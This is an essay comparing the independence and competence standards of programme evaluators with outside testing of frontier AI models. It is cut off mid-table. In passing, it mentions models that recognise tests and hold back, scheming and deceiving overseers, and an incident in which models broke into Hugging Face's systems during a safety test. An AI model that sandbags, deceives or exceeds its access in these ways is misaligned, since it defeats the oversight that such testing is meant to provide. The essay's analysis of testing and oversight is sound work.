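# What the evaluation profession teaches about the independence of third-party AI model testers

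## Programme evaluation and frontier model testing: the background

Programme evaluation is the systematic judgement of the merit or worth of a programme, policy or product. Professional evaluators work for governments, charities, development banks and school systems, and many spend their careers judging organisations that hire them, pay them and decide what they may see. Since the early 2020s, a much smaller group of organisations has begun similar work in artificial intelligence, testing the most capable models from outside the companies that build them. Lately they have begun to examine the companies too. These testers also depend on the organisations they judge, so the evaluation profession's experience of staying independent may be useful to them, though some of it does not transfer well.

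### What programme evaluators do

Suppose a school district buys a reading programme for its seven-year-olds, with new books, scripted lessons and two days of training for every teacher. After a year, the district wants to know whether to keep it. An evaluator might compare pupils' reading scores with those in similar schools without the programme, sit in on lessons to see whether teachers follow the script, and work out how much each point of improvement cost. The evaluator may find that scores barely improved, and the official who argued for the purchase will be among the first to read the report.

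Evaluators call the thing they judge the evaluand. The American Evaluation Association (AEA) gives a programme, a product and a performance as examples, so the term can cover an AI model. The commissioner is whoever orders the evaluation and usually pays for it, in this case the district. The AEA adopted its ethical code, the *Guiding Principles For Evaluators*, in 1994 and last updated it in 2025.

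In an internal evaluation, employees of the organisation that runs the programme assess it, such as staff in a school district's research office. In an external evaluation, the district hires outsiders, such as a university team. Internal evaluators know the schools and can get data quickly, but they answer to people with a stake in the result. External evaluators have no boss in the district, but they may want its next contract, and they still need its staff to give them access to classrooms. An evaluator can therefore be external without being entirely free to report bad news.

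### Frontier models and the organisations that test them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests. The paper proposes outside audits, and several of its authors work for organisations that would carry them out. Developers are the companies that train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer usually publishes a system card with each new model, describing the tests that informed its release and the risks found. Most of a system card is the developer's account of its own work.

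A third-party test is an examination by an organisation outside the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Outside teams may test a particular capability with their own methods. They may instead review the methods OpenAI used. In the third arrangement, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score its help. For GPT-5, outside teams examined, among other things, how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work. Summaries of such tests often appear in the system card, and some testers publish longer reports.

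The same few organisations do much of this work:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because, as TIME reported, she thought a neutral outside body should be developing such tests.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which means a model pursuing aims of its own while hiding them from the people in charge of it.
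- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for studying how AI models behave and what goes on inside them.
- Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit best known for "AI control", methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its operators.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the maker of a test of practical virology knowledge.
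- Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.
- Faculty is a British AI company that belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that researches AI risks and tests models, often before release.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its counterpart in the US Department of Commerce.

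### Testing, verifying and investigating

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for everything these organisations do. It helps to distinguish testing a model, verifying a developer's claim and investigating an incident, because access that is enough for one can be nearly useless for another.

Above all, testers need access to the model, and ordinary customer access is often not enough. Testers can learn little about what a model knows of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them, so OpenAI has given some testers versions with fewer safeguards. It has also given some testers the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, where they may catch a model underperforming on purpose. Large tests also require many queries, but according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers often share a single connection with other testers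 and soon hit its usage cap. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless credit such tests by UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Verification starts with a developer's assertion. Brundage and colleagues describe it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give the example of a figure for the computing power used in training. Questioning the model cannot confirm that figure, so the verifier needs documents and people who can explain them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that the company's models might covertly sabotage work entrusted to them, it received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a later Anthropic risk report, METR could draw on five passages missing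 from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Other reviews draw on much less material. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether an argument is coherent, but will find it much harder to judge whether its factual premises are true.

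When outsiders cannot run a test themselves, they can also verify the developer's test instead. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for this experiment, so OpenAI ran it in-house and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. It changed the procedure in response and explained why it did not adopt some of their recommendations.

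In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. METR then set out what a proper outside investigation of such incidents would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would have to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and interview staff. They would need complete transcripts or the environments in which the models had acted. They would also ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Access to the finished product would help little, because investigators would need to find out how the behaviour arose, and much of the evidence is in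 the developer's training records.

One organisation may do several of these jobs for the same company within a few months. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. Readers cannot infer from METR's name that it saw the same things each time. In the newest arrangement, embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work within the developer with some access to its records and staff. This arrangement could in principle serve all three purposes.

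### Four pressures on outside testers

Testers need money and computing time, and the developer has both. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors direct payment, free use of its models, or both, though some decline compensation. The company states that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the company, but assessors who want to be hired again still have a reason to do so. METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does use what it describes as significant amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. This makes METR less dependent on developers than a fee would, but a developer could still withdraw the tokens.

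Some testers told Axios that their pre-deployment window, the time they have with a model before its public release, had shrunk from weeks to days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that until recently outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. A tester who finds something serious at that point has little time to confirm it, and the developer has little time to act on it without delaying the launch.

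Contracts limit what testers may disclose. Excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements require assessors to submit research publications for written approval, and define confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A redaction right is a developer's contractual power to have material removed from an evaluator's report. Developers do not always use this right. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but cut nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that material had been cut.

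The last pressure, which is harder to find in a contract, is that organisations testing unreleased models owe part of their standing to the developers who give them access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing windows, limited access and costly benchmarks to this voluntary arrangement. If he is right, longer windows alone would not fix the underlying problem.

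METR has been unusually frank about how this affects its own judgement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies shaped the design of the exercise and made METR selective about which redactions to contest. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak and marginal claims is reasonable editing. But an evaluator that did not need good relations with companies would presumably apply the same filter to flattering claims, and readers cannot check whether METR did.

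### How far the comparison goes

Frontier model testing most resembles programme evaluation where a client controls access and would prefer good news. The evaluator of the reading programme needs the district's test scores and its permission to enter classrooms, and may need its consent to publish. Brundage and colleagues describe much the same position in AI, where developers grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

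If anything, the AI tester's client is more powerful than the programme evaluator's. In the school example, the publisher wrote the reading programme, the district pays the evaluator and the head teachers let her into their schools. At least one of them may want the truth. A frontier developer often builds the model, pays the tester and controls the tester's access itself. The closest parallel is therefore an evaluation that the publisher commissions of its own reading programme.

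Model testing involves more secrecy than programme evaluation, and this is the first weakness in the comparison. An evaluator of a reading programme protects the pupils' identities and can then publish nearly everything else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Testers have had to build their own systems for handling such material. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. A general rule that evaluators should share their data therefore cannot apply unchanged to model testing. However, information can be redacted because it is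 hazardous or because it is embarrassing, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

There are also few people who can do the work. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explained that the organisation has to compete with frontier laboratories for staff. Materials can be expensive as well. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a harder hacking benchmark he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers of frontier models also have only a handful of possible clients, whereas a programme evaluator who falls out with one school district can look for work in another. Established testers might have some leverage, since a developer that wants a credible outside tester has few to choose from, but none of them can easily give up a client.

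An AI system also changes faster than a reading programme, which stays roughly the same for a school year, long enough for fieldwork, a draft and a round of comments. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. According to Chan, models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Teachers, too, may give a better lesson when observed, but the evaluator can check the pupils' reading at the end of the year. There is no equally dependable check for a model that behaves well only under observation.

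Schools have long-established reading tests, and evaluators know a good deal about what the scores mean. No comparable tests exist for the most serious questions about AI. UK AISI considers the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can support. She says companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Independence cannot supply the missing method, but it bears on the narrower problem of whether testers will report candidly what their imperfect methods show, and say so when those methods could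 not settle the question.

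## What the profession's principles say about independence

An evaluator may withhold bad news because she fears losing the work or because she has come to like the people she is judging. Structural independence guards against that fear. It means her appointment, funding and reporting lines are set up so that the people she judges cannot dismiss her, cut her budget or hold back her report. Behavioural independence is her ability and willingness to report unwelcome findings candidly. An evaluator can have either kind without the other. For example, one with a guaranteed salary may still be too timid to report what she found.

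Four texts contain most of the profession's rules on independence. American associations wrote two of them, for evaluators and evaluations of every kind. Networks of international institutions wrote the other two, mainly for their own evaluation offices. The difference in audience matters because an association of individual evaluators has no power over the evaluators' clients, while a development bank can make rules for its own managers.

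### The American Evaluation Association's principles

The board of the American Evaluation Association (AEA) told the task force drafting its principles to keep them general and not to write specific standards of practice. The 1994 text, in *A Report from the AEA Task Force*, gave evaluators a duty to disclose any role or relationship that might pose a "significant" conflict of interest, and to mention the conflict in their reports. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could bias an evaluator's judgement, or could reasonably appear to. Evaluators were also to be explicit, where appropriate, about their own and their clients' interests in the outcome, including financial, political and career interests. An evaluator who hopes for another contract from the same client has such an interest.

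The 2004 revision was stricter. The AEA now expected evaluators to disclose conflicts before accepting an assignment, when the client could still find someone else. It also dropped the word "significant" from the disclosure rule and extended the rule to the appearance of a conflict. An evaluator who accepted the assignment despite a conflict had to describe it clearly in her reports. The 2018 revision kept the early disclosure requirement and added a duty to manage or mitigate conflicts during the work.

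In the current version, from 2025, the AEA extends disclosure to actual, perceived and potential conflicts, but the clause does not mention reports. An evaluator who tells her client about a conflict and takes sensible steps to contain it seems to have complied, even if the report's readers never learn of it. A neighbouring clause, read strictly, could require her to tell them too, since under it evaluators communicate all aspects of an evaluation, including its limitations, to the people with an interest in it.

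The AEA's clause on disclosing funding became weaker in 2025. In 1994 evaluators were to disclose all sources of financial support "barring compelling reason to the contrary", and in 2004 the AEA removed that exception. The 2018 text still covered all sources, but the 2025 text covers only "relevant" ones. The AEA does not define the word, so evaluators must decide for themselves which sources are relevant. A nonprofit tester with a dozen donors, one of whom owns shares in the developer, could decide that this donor is not relevant and leave the donation undisclosed.

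The AEA's toughest clause is about misleading methods. If an evaluator thinks a procedure is likely to produce misleading conclusions, and talking to the client does not help, the 1994 text allowed her to decline the work and the 2004 text said she should. For evaluators who could not decline, both versions suggested going to more senior people, attaching a dissenting letter or refusing to sign the final document. The 2025 version keeps the duty to decline when unresolved concerns compromise the findings. There is no matching duty to decline because of a conflict of interest.

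The AEA has also never treated payment by the client as a disqualification. The 1994 and 2004 texts describe a "special relationship" with the client who funds or requests the evaluation, and they require evaluators to meet that client's legitimate needs where feasible. When those needs conflict with honest inquiry, evaluators should discuss the conflict openly, consider whether to continue, and make clear any serious limitation that results. The 2025 version drops the phrase "special relationship" but has no rule about who may pay.

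### Standards for the evaluation itself

While the AEA's principles govern how evaluators behave, the *Program Evaluation Standards* of the Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation describe what a good evaluation looks like, whoever carries it out. The committee dates from 1975 and is a coalition of professional associations. More than 400 people took part in the reviews, field trials and hearings for the third edition, published in 2010. Evaluators use the standards well beyond education.

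One standard calls for formal agreements that make everyone's obligations explicit. This matters because an evaluator whose contract omits the right to publish will have to negotiate for it after the client has seen the results. Another standard calls for complete descriptions of findings, limitations and conclusions to all stakeholders, unless that would violate "legal and propriety obligations". This exception is wide because a confidentiality agreement creates a legal obligation, so a client who insists on a strict one can narrow the duty to disclose before the work begins.

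Under the standard on conflicts of interest, evaluations should openly and honestly identify and address real or perceived conflicts. This statement does not require anyone to avoid a conflict, and "address" could mean replacing the evaluator or adding a sentence to an appendix. The committee cautions that its one-line statements do not fully convey any standard, and its book gives detailed guidance on applying the standards.

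The committee also encourages external metaevaluation, in which outsiders evaluate the evaluation. When outsiders have checked an evaluator's work, readers don't have to rely as much on trust that she is independent. But outsiders need to see the data and methods to do this, so a client who restricts disclosure also limits what they can check.

### Rules for evaluation offices

The United Nations Evaluation Group's *Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016) go further, covering both behavioural and organisational independence. The group brings together the evaluation units of UN agencies, and had 47 of them at the time. Evaluators must be able to work impartially and express their assessment freely, without risk to their careers. The central evaluation office must be separate from management, set its own agenda, have adequate resources, and report directly to the governing body or the executive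 head. The head of evaluation may publish reports without undue influence from anyone.

Evaluators in the UN system are supposed to avoid conflicts of interest, whereas the AEA's members need only disclose and manage them. Nobody may join an evaluation team if they have been directly responsible for setting the policy or for designing or managing the programme, or expect to be in the near future. The agency must select its evaluators through a transparent and competitive process. It should also keep people with strong professional opinions on the subject off the team, and consult them as advisers if it needs their expertise. That last condition would presumably rule out many AI testers, since strong opinions about AI risk are a common reason for taking up the work.

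The UN group also places duties on the organisation under evaluation. The organisation's management must respond formally to each evaluation, say whether it agrees with each recommendation and why, and set out dated, checkable actions for those it accepts. Key reports should be public. If some kinds of material have to stay private, the governing body should agree the conditions for this in advance.

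The most detailed rules come from the heads of evaluation at the multilateral development banks, the European Investment Bank and the International Monetary Fund, who make up the Evaluation Cooperation Group. In 2003 they adopted a framework with four dimensions, which the Evaluation Cooperation Group breaks down into indicators:

- Organisational independence means that the evaluation unit sits outside the departments it evaluates, answers to the head of the organisation or its board, and has access to all the information it needs.
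- Behavioural independence is the "ability and willingness to issue strong, high quality, and uncompromising reports". One indicator is whether the unit has in fact criticised the organisation's results.
- Protection from outside interference means that evaluators decide the design, scope, timing and conduct of their work, and that no external authority can overrule their judgement about what a report should contain.
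- Avoidance of conflicts of interest means enforced rules that keep people from evaluating anything in which they have a financial stake, have held a decision-making role, are seeking a job, or have a close relative with influence.

Oddly, the group classifies a protected budget and the freedom to choose topics as part of behavioural independence, probably because evaluators find it easier to be candid when nobody can punish them by cutting their budget.

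The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Good Practice Standards on Independence of International Financial Institutions’ Central Evaluation Departments* (2010) turn the four dimensions into practical arrangements. The board appoints the head of evaluation, and only the board can dismiss her, for poor performance or misconduct. She cannot take a staff job in the institution afterwards, so she has no reason to please managers in the hope of a later job. Managers may comment on a draft report, but they have no power to clear it, restrict its content or approve the evaluation budget. Evaluation staff must not suffer for the judgements they report.

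Even here there are exceptions for commercial secrets. A bank may keep evaluators away from a private client if contact could damage the bank's financial interests or materially raise the risk of a lawsuit, and it may decline to publish evaluations of individual private-sector projects. But an annual report should include the number of cases in which it restricted access. AI developers could adopt that rule almost unchanged. They could still refuse evaluators' requests, but readers would learn how often they had done so.

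### What the codes allow, and who can enforce them

None of the four texts forbids the evaluated organisation to pay for its evaluation. The development banks pay for their own evaluation departments, but they do not let the managers whose work is under review control the money. This requires a board above those managers to control it instead.

The AEA's current principles also protect publication only in part. They make the sharing of data and findings subject to confidentiality agreements, and do not require evaluators to refuse agreements that are too restrictive. A prudent funder will raise publication early. AmeriCorps, a US government agency, asks grantees who hire evaluators to consider whether the evaluator can release findings independently of both the grantee and the agency.

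The two American texts have very little force. The American Evaluation Association (AEA) states that its principles are not rules for sanctioning violators. The principles also give no direct guidance to funders or other commissioners, according to the CDC's *Program Evaluation’s Foundational Documents*. An evaluator can therefore follow every principle while her client suppresses the report. The Joint Committee's standards are an approved American National Standard, but compliance is voluntary. The AEA says on its summary page, *The Program Evaluation Standards*, that it supports the committee's work but has not formally adopted the standards.

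The UN norms have somewhat more force. Members of the United Nations Evaluation Group commit to "implementing progressively" the norms, which lets them set their own pace. But the group also requires evaluation staff and consultants to commit in writing to a code of conduct that covers independence and impartiality, so an agency can at least hold individuals to it.

A development bank can go furthest in enforcing the rules, by writing them into a mandate that its board approves. The Evaluation Cooperation Group intends its standards to be used in self-assessments, board reviews, and peer reviews by a panel that should consist mostly of independent outsiders. Colleagues and superiors still do the enforcing, without the backing of a court or regulator, and a board that sides with management can ignore a bad review.

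Robert Picciotto, in *The Value of Evaluation Standards*, compared the published norms of several national evaluation societies and found that the profession had no enforcement or certification mechanism at the time. He noted that a commissioner and an evaluator can still make any of these norms mandatory by writing them into their contract. AI testers and developers could already do this, but the developer, which usually has the stronger bargaining position, would have to agree to limits on itself.

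### Distance and closeness

All four codes assume that evaluators should keep some distance from the people they judge, but evaluators have long disagreed about how much. Michael Scriven, a philosopher who coined many of the profession's terms, wanted a great deal. *Reflections on Independence in Evaluation* (Boehmer, Fernandez Ordonez and Sharma, 2021) quotes his complaint about evaluators who are "in bed with" a programme. He meant officials at agencies or foundations who monitor a programme they championed and sometimes invented. Even an honest official in that position can judge the programme poorly.

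Scriven's most radical proposal, made in 1972, was goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator avoids learning what the programme is supposed to achieve. She keeps her contact with its managers to a minimum, observes what the programme does to the people it serves, and compares those effects with what the people need. An evaluator who knows that a reading programme is meant to raise reading scores will measure those scores, and may miss that teachers have stopped teaching science to make room for the new lessons. Not knowing the goals keeps her from adopting the managers' idea of success, and the lack of contact gives them few chances to win her over.

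One objection to independence is that managers may have no use for the evaluator's report. Michael Patton's *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, first published in 1978, centres on this problem. Patton had studied twenty evaluations of federal health programmes and found that their use depended heavily on whether some identifiable person cared about the findings, which he called the personal factor. He therefore has evaluators find those people at the start and choose the questions with them. Before collecting any data, evaluators also show them made-up results and ask what they would do in each case. This is a good answer to the charge that closeness makes evaluators lenient, because a manager who has said in advance which result would count as failure will find it harder to explain that result away.

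David Fetterman went further still with empowerment evaluation, which he presented to the AEA as its president in 1993. In this approach, the people who run and use a programme evaluate it themselves, with a professional evaluator as their coach. They agree on the programme's mission, rate how well each of its main activities is going, and decide what to improve and what evidence would show improvement. Fetterman argues that insiders know where the problems are and will act on conclusions they have reached themselves. He responds to the worry about bias by saying that an outside evaluation can still take place alongside the internal one.

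Scriven did not accept this as evaluation. He argued that coaching people to examine their own work may help them, but they have a stake in the answer, and a professional who leaves the judgement to them gives up the part of the job that most needs an outsider. Picciotto makes the related point that evaluations should not be judged by how useful clients find them, just as auditors are not judged by the profits of the companies they audit. He calls judging evaluations this way a moral hazard, because it encourages "feel-good" evaluations that tell managers what they want to hear.

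Boehmer and colleagues, writing from the World Bank's evaluation office, take a position between the two camps. In their account, independence reduces bias, which makes findings more credible, which makes people more likely to use them, which should improve results. Any of these steps can fail. Even a fully independent report is useless if it arrives after the decision, and so is a timely report that nobody believes. They add that people often see independence as a threat to the use of findings, "not necessarily correctly".

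Much of the disagreement depends on who will rely on the findings. A school official who wants to improve teacher training can judge for herself whether the evaluator's advice is any good, and if the two have become too friendly, she suffers much of the harm. A parent reading the same report can't tell what the evaluator left out, so the parent needs the evaluator to have stayed independent of the official. Frontier AI tests serve both kinds of reader, since the developer's engineers want to fix the model and people outside the company want to know whether to trust it.

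It also helps to distinguish closeness to information from closeness to the people who control the evaluator's future. The Evaluation Cooperation Group wants evaluators to have wide access to staff and records but bans management from clearing their reports, and it stresses that independence does not mean isolation. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office likewise warns against evaluators becoming so detached that they avoid interaction. Patton and Fetterman's case for closeness is most convincing when it concerns information, and Scriven's case for distance when it concerns control. The two kinds of closeness can't be fully separated, because the interviews that inform an evaluator also introduce her to likeable people who are working hard. Scriven would have her skip many of those interviews, but someone investigating an incident like the Hugging Face break-in can hardly do without them.

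### Eight questions to ask of any arrangement

Each code identifies points where an organisation could influence how it is judged. Together, the codes yield eight questions that apply to both school evaluations and model tests.

| Question | Main support in the codes | Where the question goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | United Nations Evaluation Group, standard 4.8: transparent, competitive selection. Evaluation Cooperation Group, practice 2.1: the board appoints the head. | |
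| Who pays? | AEA, clause C7: disclose relevant funding. Evaluation Cooperation Group, practice 4.2: management does not approve the budget. | It counts free use of a product as payment. |
| Who sets the questions? | United Nations Evaluation Group, norm 4: the evaluation office sets the agenda. Evaluation Cooperation Group, third dimension: evaluators determine design and scope. | |
| What access and time does the evaluator get? | Evaluation Cooperation Group, practice 1.4: unrestricted access to staff and records. United Nations Evaluation Group, norm 4: free access to information. | It asks whether the time is long enough. |
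| Who controls publication? | Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation, standard P5: complete findings to all stakeholders. United Nations Evaluation Group, norm 4 and standard 1.5: publication without undue influence. | |
| Who receives the findings and must respond? | United Nations Evaluation Group, standard 1.4: a formal management response. Evaluation Cooperation Group, practices 5.1 and 5.4: reports go to the board, and evaluators track what management does. | |
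| What other ties exist? | AEA, clause C2, and Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation, standard P6: disclose or address conflicts. United Nations Evaluation Group, norm 5: no past or expected responsibility for the subject. | It covers ties between whole organisations as well as individuals' ties. |
| What protects the evaluator after an unwelcome finding? | Evaluation Cooperation Group, practice 3.2: staff must not suffer for their findings. United Nations Evaluation Group, norm 4: no harm to careers. | It extends protection from employees to outside organisations. |

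The principles are not consistent on every point. The Joint Committee wants an evaluation's purposes to be continually negotiated around stakeholders' needs, which is closer to Patton's view of who should set the questions than to the development banks' view. The Evaluation Cooperation Group lets evaluators control the timing of their work but sets no minimum time, perhaps because an office with a permanent staff and a yearly programme rarely has to finish in a week.

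The codes are hardest to apply to the last question because they protect employees, who have salaries and promotions to lose. An outside tester has a contract, and the developer can punish it by not offering another. Guidelines from the UNDP, the UN's development agency, avoid this threat by requiring a programme unit to ensure that its evaluators will not work for it in the immediate future, even on unrelated matters. Frontier AI has only a handful of testers, so under this rule each developer would soon run out of people to ask.

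### One invented contract

Suppose a developer called Halden is about to release a model and hires a nonprofit called Tern to test whether the model could help someone break into computer networks. Halden's safety director chose Tern because she had worked with it before. Under the AEA's principles, Tern need only disclose where the request came from. The UN group would expect an open competition, though with only three or four qualified testers in the world, that might be a formality. Having someone else choose the tester, such as a committee of Halden's board, would help more, because Tern will partly be judging the safety director's own work.

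Halden pays Tern $400,000, half on signing and half on delivery, whatever the result. It also gives Tern free use of its models, worth $250,000 a year, which Tern needs for its other research. The free use is the larger worry because Halden can stop it at any time without breaking the contract. Tern should disclose both. Even with disclosure, the arrangement fails the development banks' standard, because the managers whose product is being tested decide how much Tern gets.

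The contract lists forty hacking tasks, and Tern may add others only if Halden agrees. Halfway through, Tern's staff suspect that the model recognises the tasks as tests and is holding back. They propose a new set, disguised as ordinary work, and Halden replies that this is out of scope. Negotiating the list at the outset was proper under the Joint Committee's standards, but a veto over new tasks breaches the development banks' rule that evaluators determine scope. Under the AEA's strictest clause, Tern should object if the forty tasks alone would give a misleading picture, and should withdraw if Halden still refuses.

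Tern has ten working days with a near-final version of the model, but cannot see the chain of thought or interview employees. No code specifies how many days would be enough. Tern has less access than a development bank's evaluators would have, and without the chain of thought it will find it harder to check its suspicion that the model is holding back. Under every version of the AEA's principles, Tern must at least make the limitation clear in its report.

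Before publication, Halden has thirty days to remove confidential material, and it alone decides what counts as confidential. Under the UN group's approach, Halden and Tern would agree in advance on the grounds for removal, such as working attack methods and details of training. Tern could also ask for the right to state how many passages Halden cut, on which ground, and whether the cuts affected its conclusions, since none of that would reveal a secret.

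The report goes to the safety director, who has no duty to answer it or pass it on, so Halden's board may never hear of it. A UN agency's management would have to reply to every recommendation, and a development bank's evaluators would send the report directly to the bank's board. This is probably the easiest of the contract's defects to fix. It would take one clause requiring that the report go to the board and another requiring a written reply before release.

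One of Tern's five testers worked at Halden until eight months ago. She led the design of the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping hackers, and she still owns shares in the company. An evaluator following the AEA's principles would disclose these ties before accepting the work and then manage the conflict, perhaps by keeping her away from the scoring. But the UN group's rule excludes her because of her old job, and the development banks' rules exclude her because of both the job and the shares. Tern would do better to replace her. If nobody else on the staff understands the safeguards, she could brief the team as an adviser, as the UN group recommends for experts with strong views.

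Finally, Halden may end the contract on fourteen days' notice without giving a reason. Tern's director can meet the development banks' standard for staff by promising her testers that nobody will lose a job over a harsh report, but nobody can promise Tern that it won't lose the contract over one. If the contract covered Halden's next three models and Halden could end it only for a breach, Tern could publish one or two harsh reports without losing the work, though by the third model it would again be thinking about renewal.

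## Competency frameworks and who is qualified to test a model

Suppose Halden accepted every change and gave Tern a contract that met the strictest of the codes. Tern's report could still mislead its readers if nobody on its staff could tell a weak model from one that was deliberately underperforming. The testers would have to ask Halden's engineers, and the engineers' opinion would appear under Tern's name. Contract clauses about funding or publication can't prevent this, because an evaluator who cannot judge the evidence has to rely on the client's account of it.

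A tester may not know what to ask for. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But employees can be mistaken or evasive, and the tester needs some expertise to notice. When the developer's engineers blame an alarming result on a flaw in her test, they will sometimes be right, and she has to be able to tell whether they are.

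### How evaluators define competence

Jean King, Laurie Stevahn and two colleagues published a taxonomy of evaluators' skills in 2001, and most of the professional associations' later lists resemble it. The revised version, the Essential Competencies for Program Evaluators, has six domains: professional practice (ethics and standards), systematic inquiry (research methods), situational analysis (understanding a programme's setting and the interests around it), project management, interpersonal competence (such as negotiating and handling conflict), and reflective practice (knowing the limits of one's own skill and working on them). A superb statistician could still be a poor evaluator, because only one of these domains is mainly about research technique.

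The *2018 AEA Evaluator Competencies* covers five domains: professional practice, methodology, context, planning and management, and interpersonal skills. Reflective practice is now part of professional practice. The AEA awards no credential, but evaluators can score themselves from 0 to 6 on each competency, using a form from the Minnesota Evaluation Studies Institute. The form describes novices as "unaware of potential problems", and novices who fit that description will probably score themselves too high.

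The Canadian Evaluation Society has turned its list into a qualification, the Credentialed Evaluator designation, which it launched in 2010. Candidates need a graduate degree, or a graduate certificate or diploma in evaluation. Since September 2024 they have also needed three years of full-time experience, up from two. They explain in writing how they meet each of the society's 36 competencies, in at most 1,000 characters each, and reviewers pass or fail every answer. According to *Group Mentoring Program to Support the Credentialed Evaluator (CE) Designation* (Beaudin and Lifshitz, 2025), candidates must pass 70% of the competencies in each of five domains. Two competencies in reflective practice, which the society defines to include theory, standards and ethics, are now compulsory. Anyone may practise without the designation. There is no exam, so reviewers rely heavily on candidates' descriptions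 of their own work.

By August 2019, 441 people had earned the designation, according to Benoît Gauthier's *The professionalization of evaluation practice* (2019). Gauthier, a former president of the society, says that Canadian employers and commissioners now routinely treat it as an asset. But the evaluators interviewed for Three Hive Consulting's *So You Want To Be A CE* (2023) said that few workplaces explicitly value it, and they complained about the time and the cost, which was $485 to apply plus $195 for membership. The article's author took three years to finish her application.

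### Whether credentials improve evaluations

Gauthier's best evidence is an outside evaluation of the programme in 2015 by the Claremont Evaluation Centre in California. It generally confirmed that the programme was moving towards its objectives, which included influencing the quality of practice. Gauthier, then the society's president, insisted that the evaluators interview vocal critics, but they had trouble finding them. His summary mentions no comparison between reports by credentialed evaluators and reports by others, which would test more directly whether the credential works.

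Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. Lawson, Hunter and McDavid (2020), in *Predicting Credentialed Evaluator Status*, analysed the society's membership database and found that credential holders tend to have doctorates, long experience and jobs in the private sector. If their reports were better, the doctorates and experience might explain it. The finding also fits a little awkwardly with Gauthier's view that the programme's model suits beginners. *Professional Standards for Evaluators* describes the original plan for three levels of designation with increasingly demanding criteria. By 2019 the society had still not created an advanced one.

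Gauthier also sets out the case against credentials. A small group could impose its views on everyone else, strict standards could discourage new methods, and high barriers could keep out talented people. He adds concerns from a 2013 US National Research Council report on cybersecurity, a field much closer to model testing. The council feared that common qualifications would slow innovation where conditions change rapidly, and that employers who relied on them too much would screen out some of the best candidates. Gauthier replies that in Canada the credential attracted newcomers, and that the society revised its competencies after ten years. Revising them that often may be enough for programme evaluation, but a list of model-testing skills written ten years ago would not have included reading a chain of thought.

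### The domains applied to model testing

The AEA's five domains fit model testing fairly well, as some invented examples show.

| Domain | Evaluating a reading programme | Testing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
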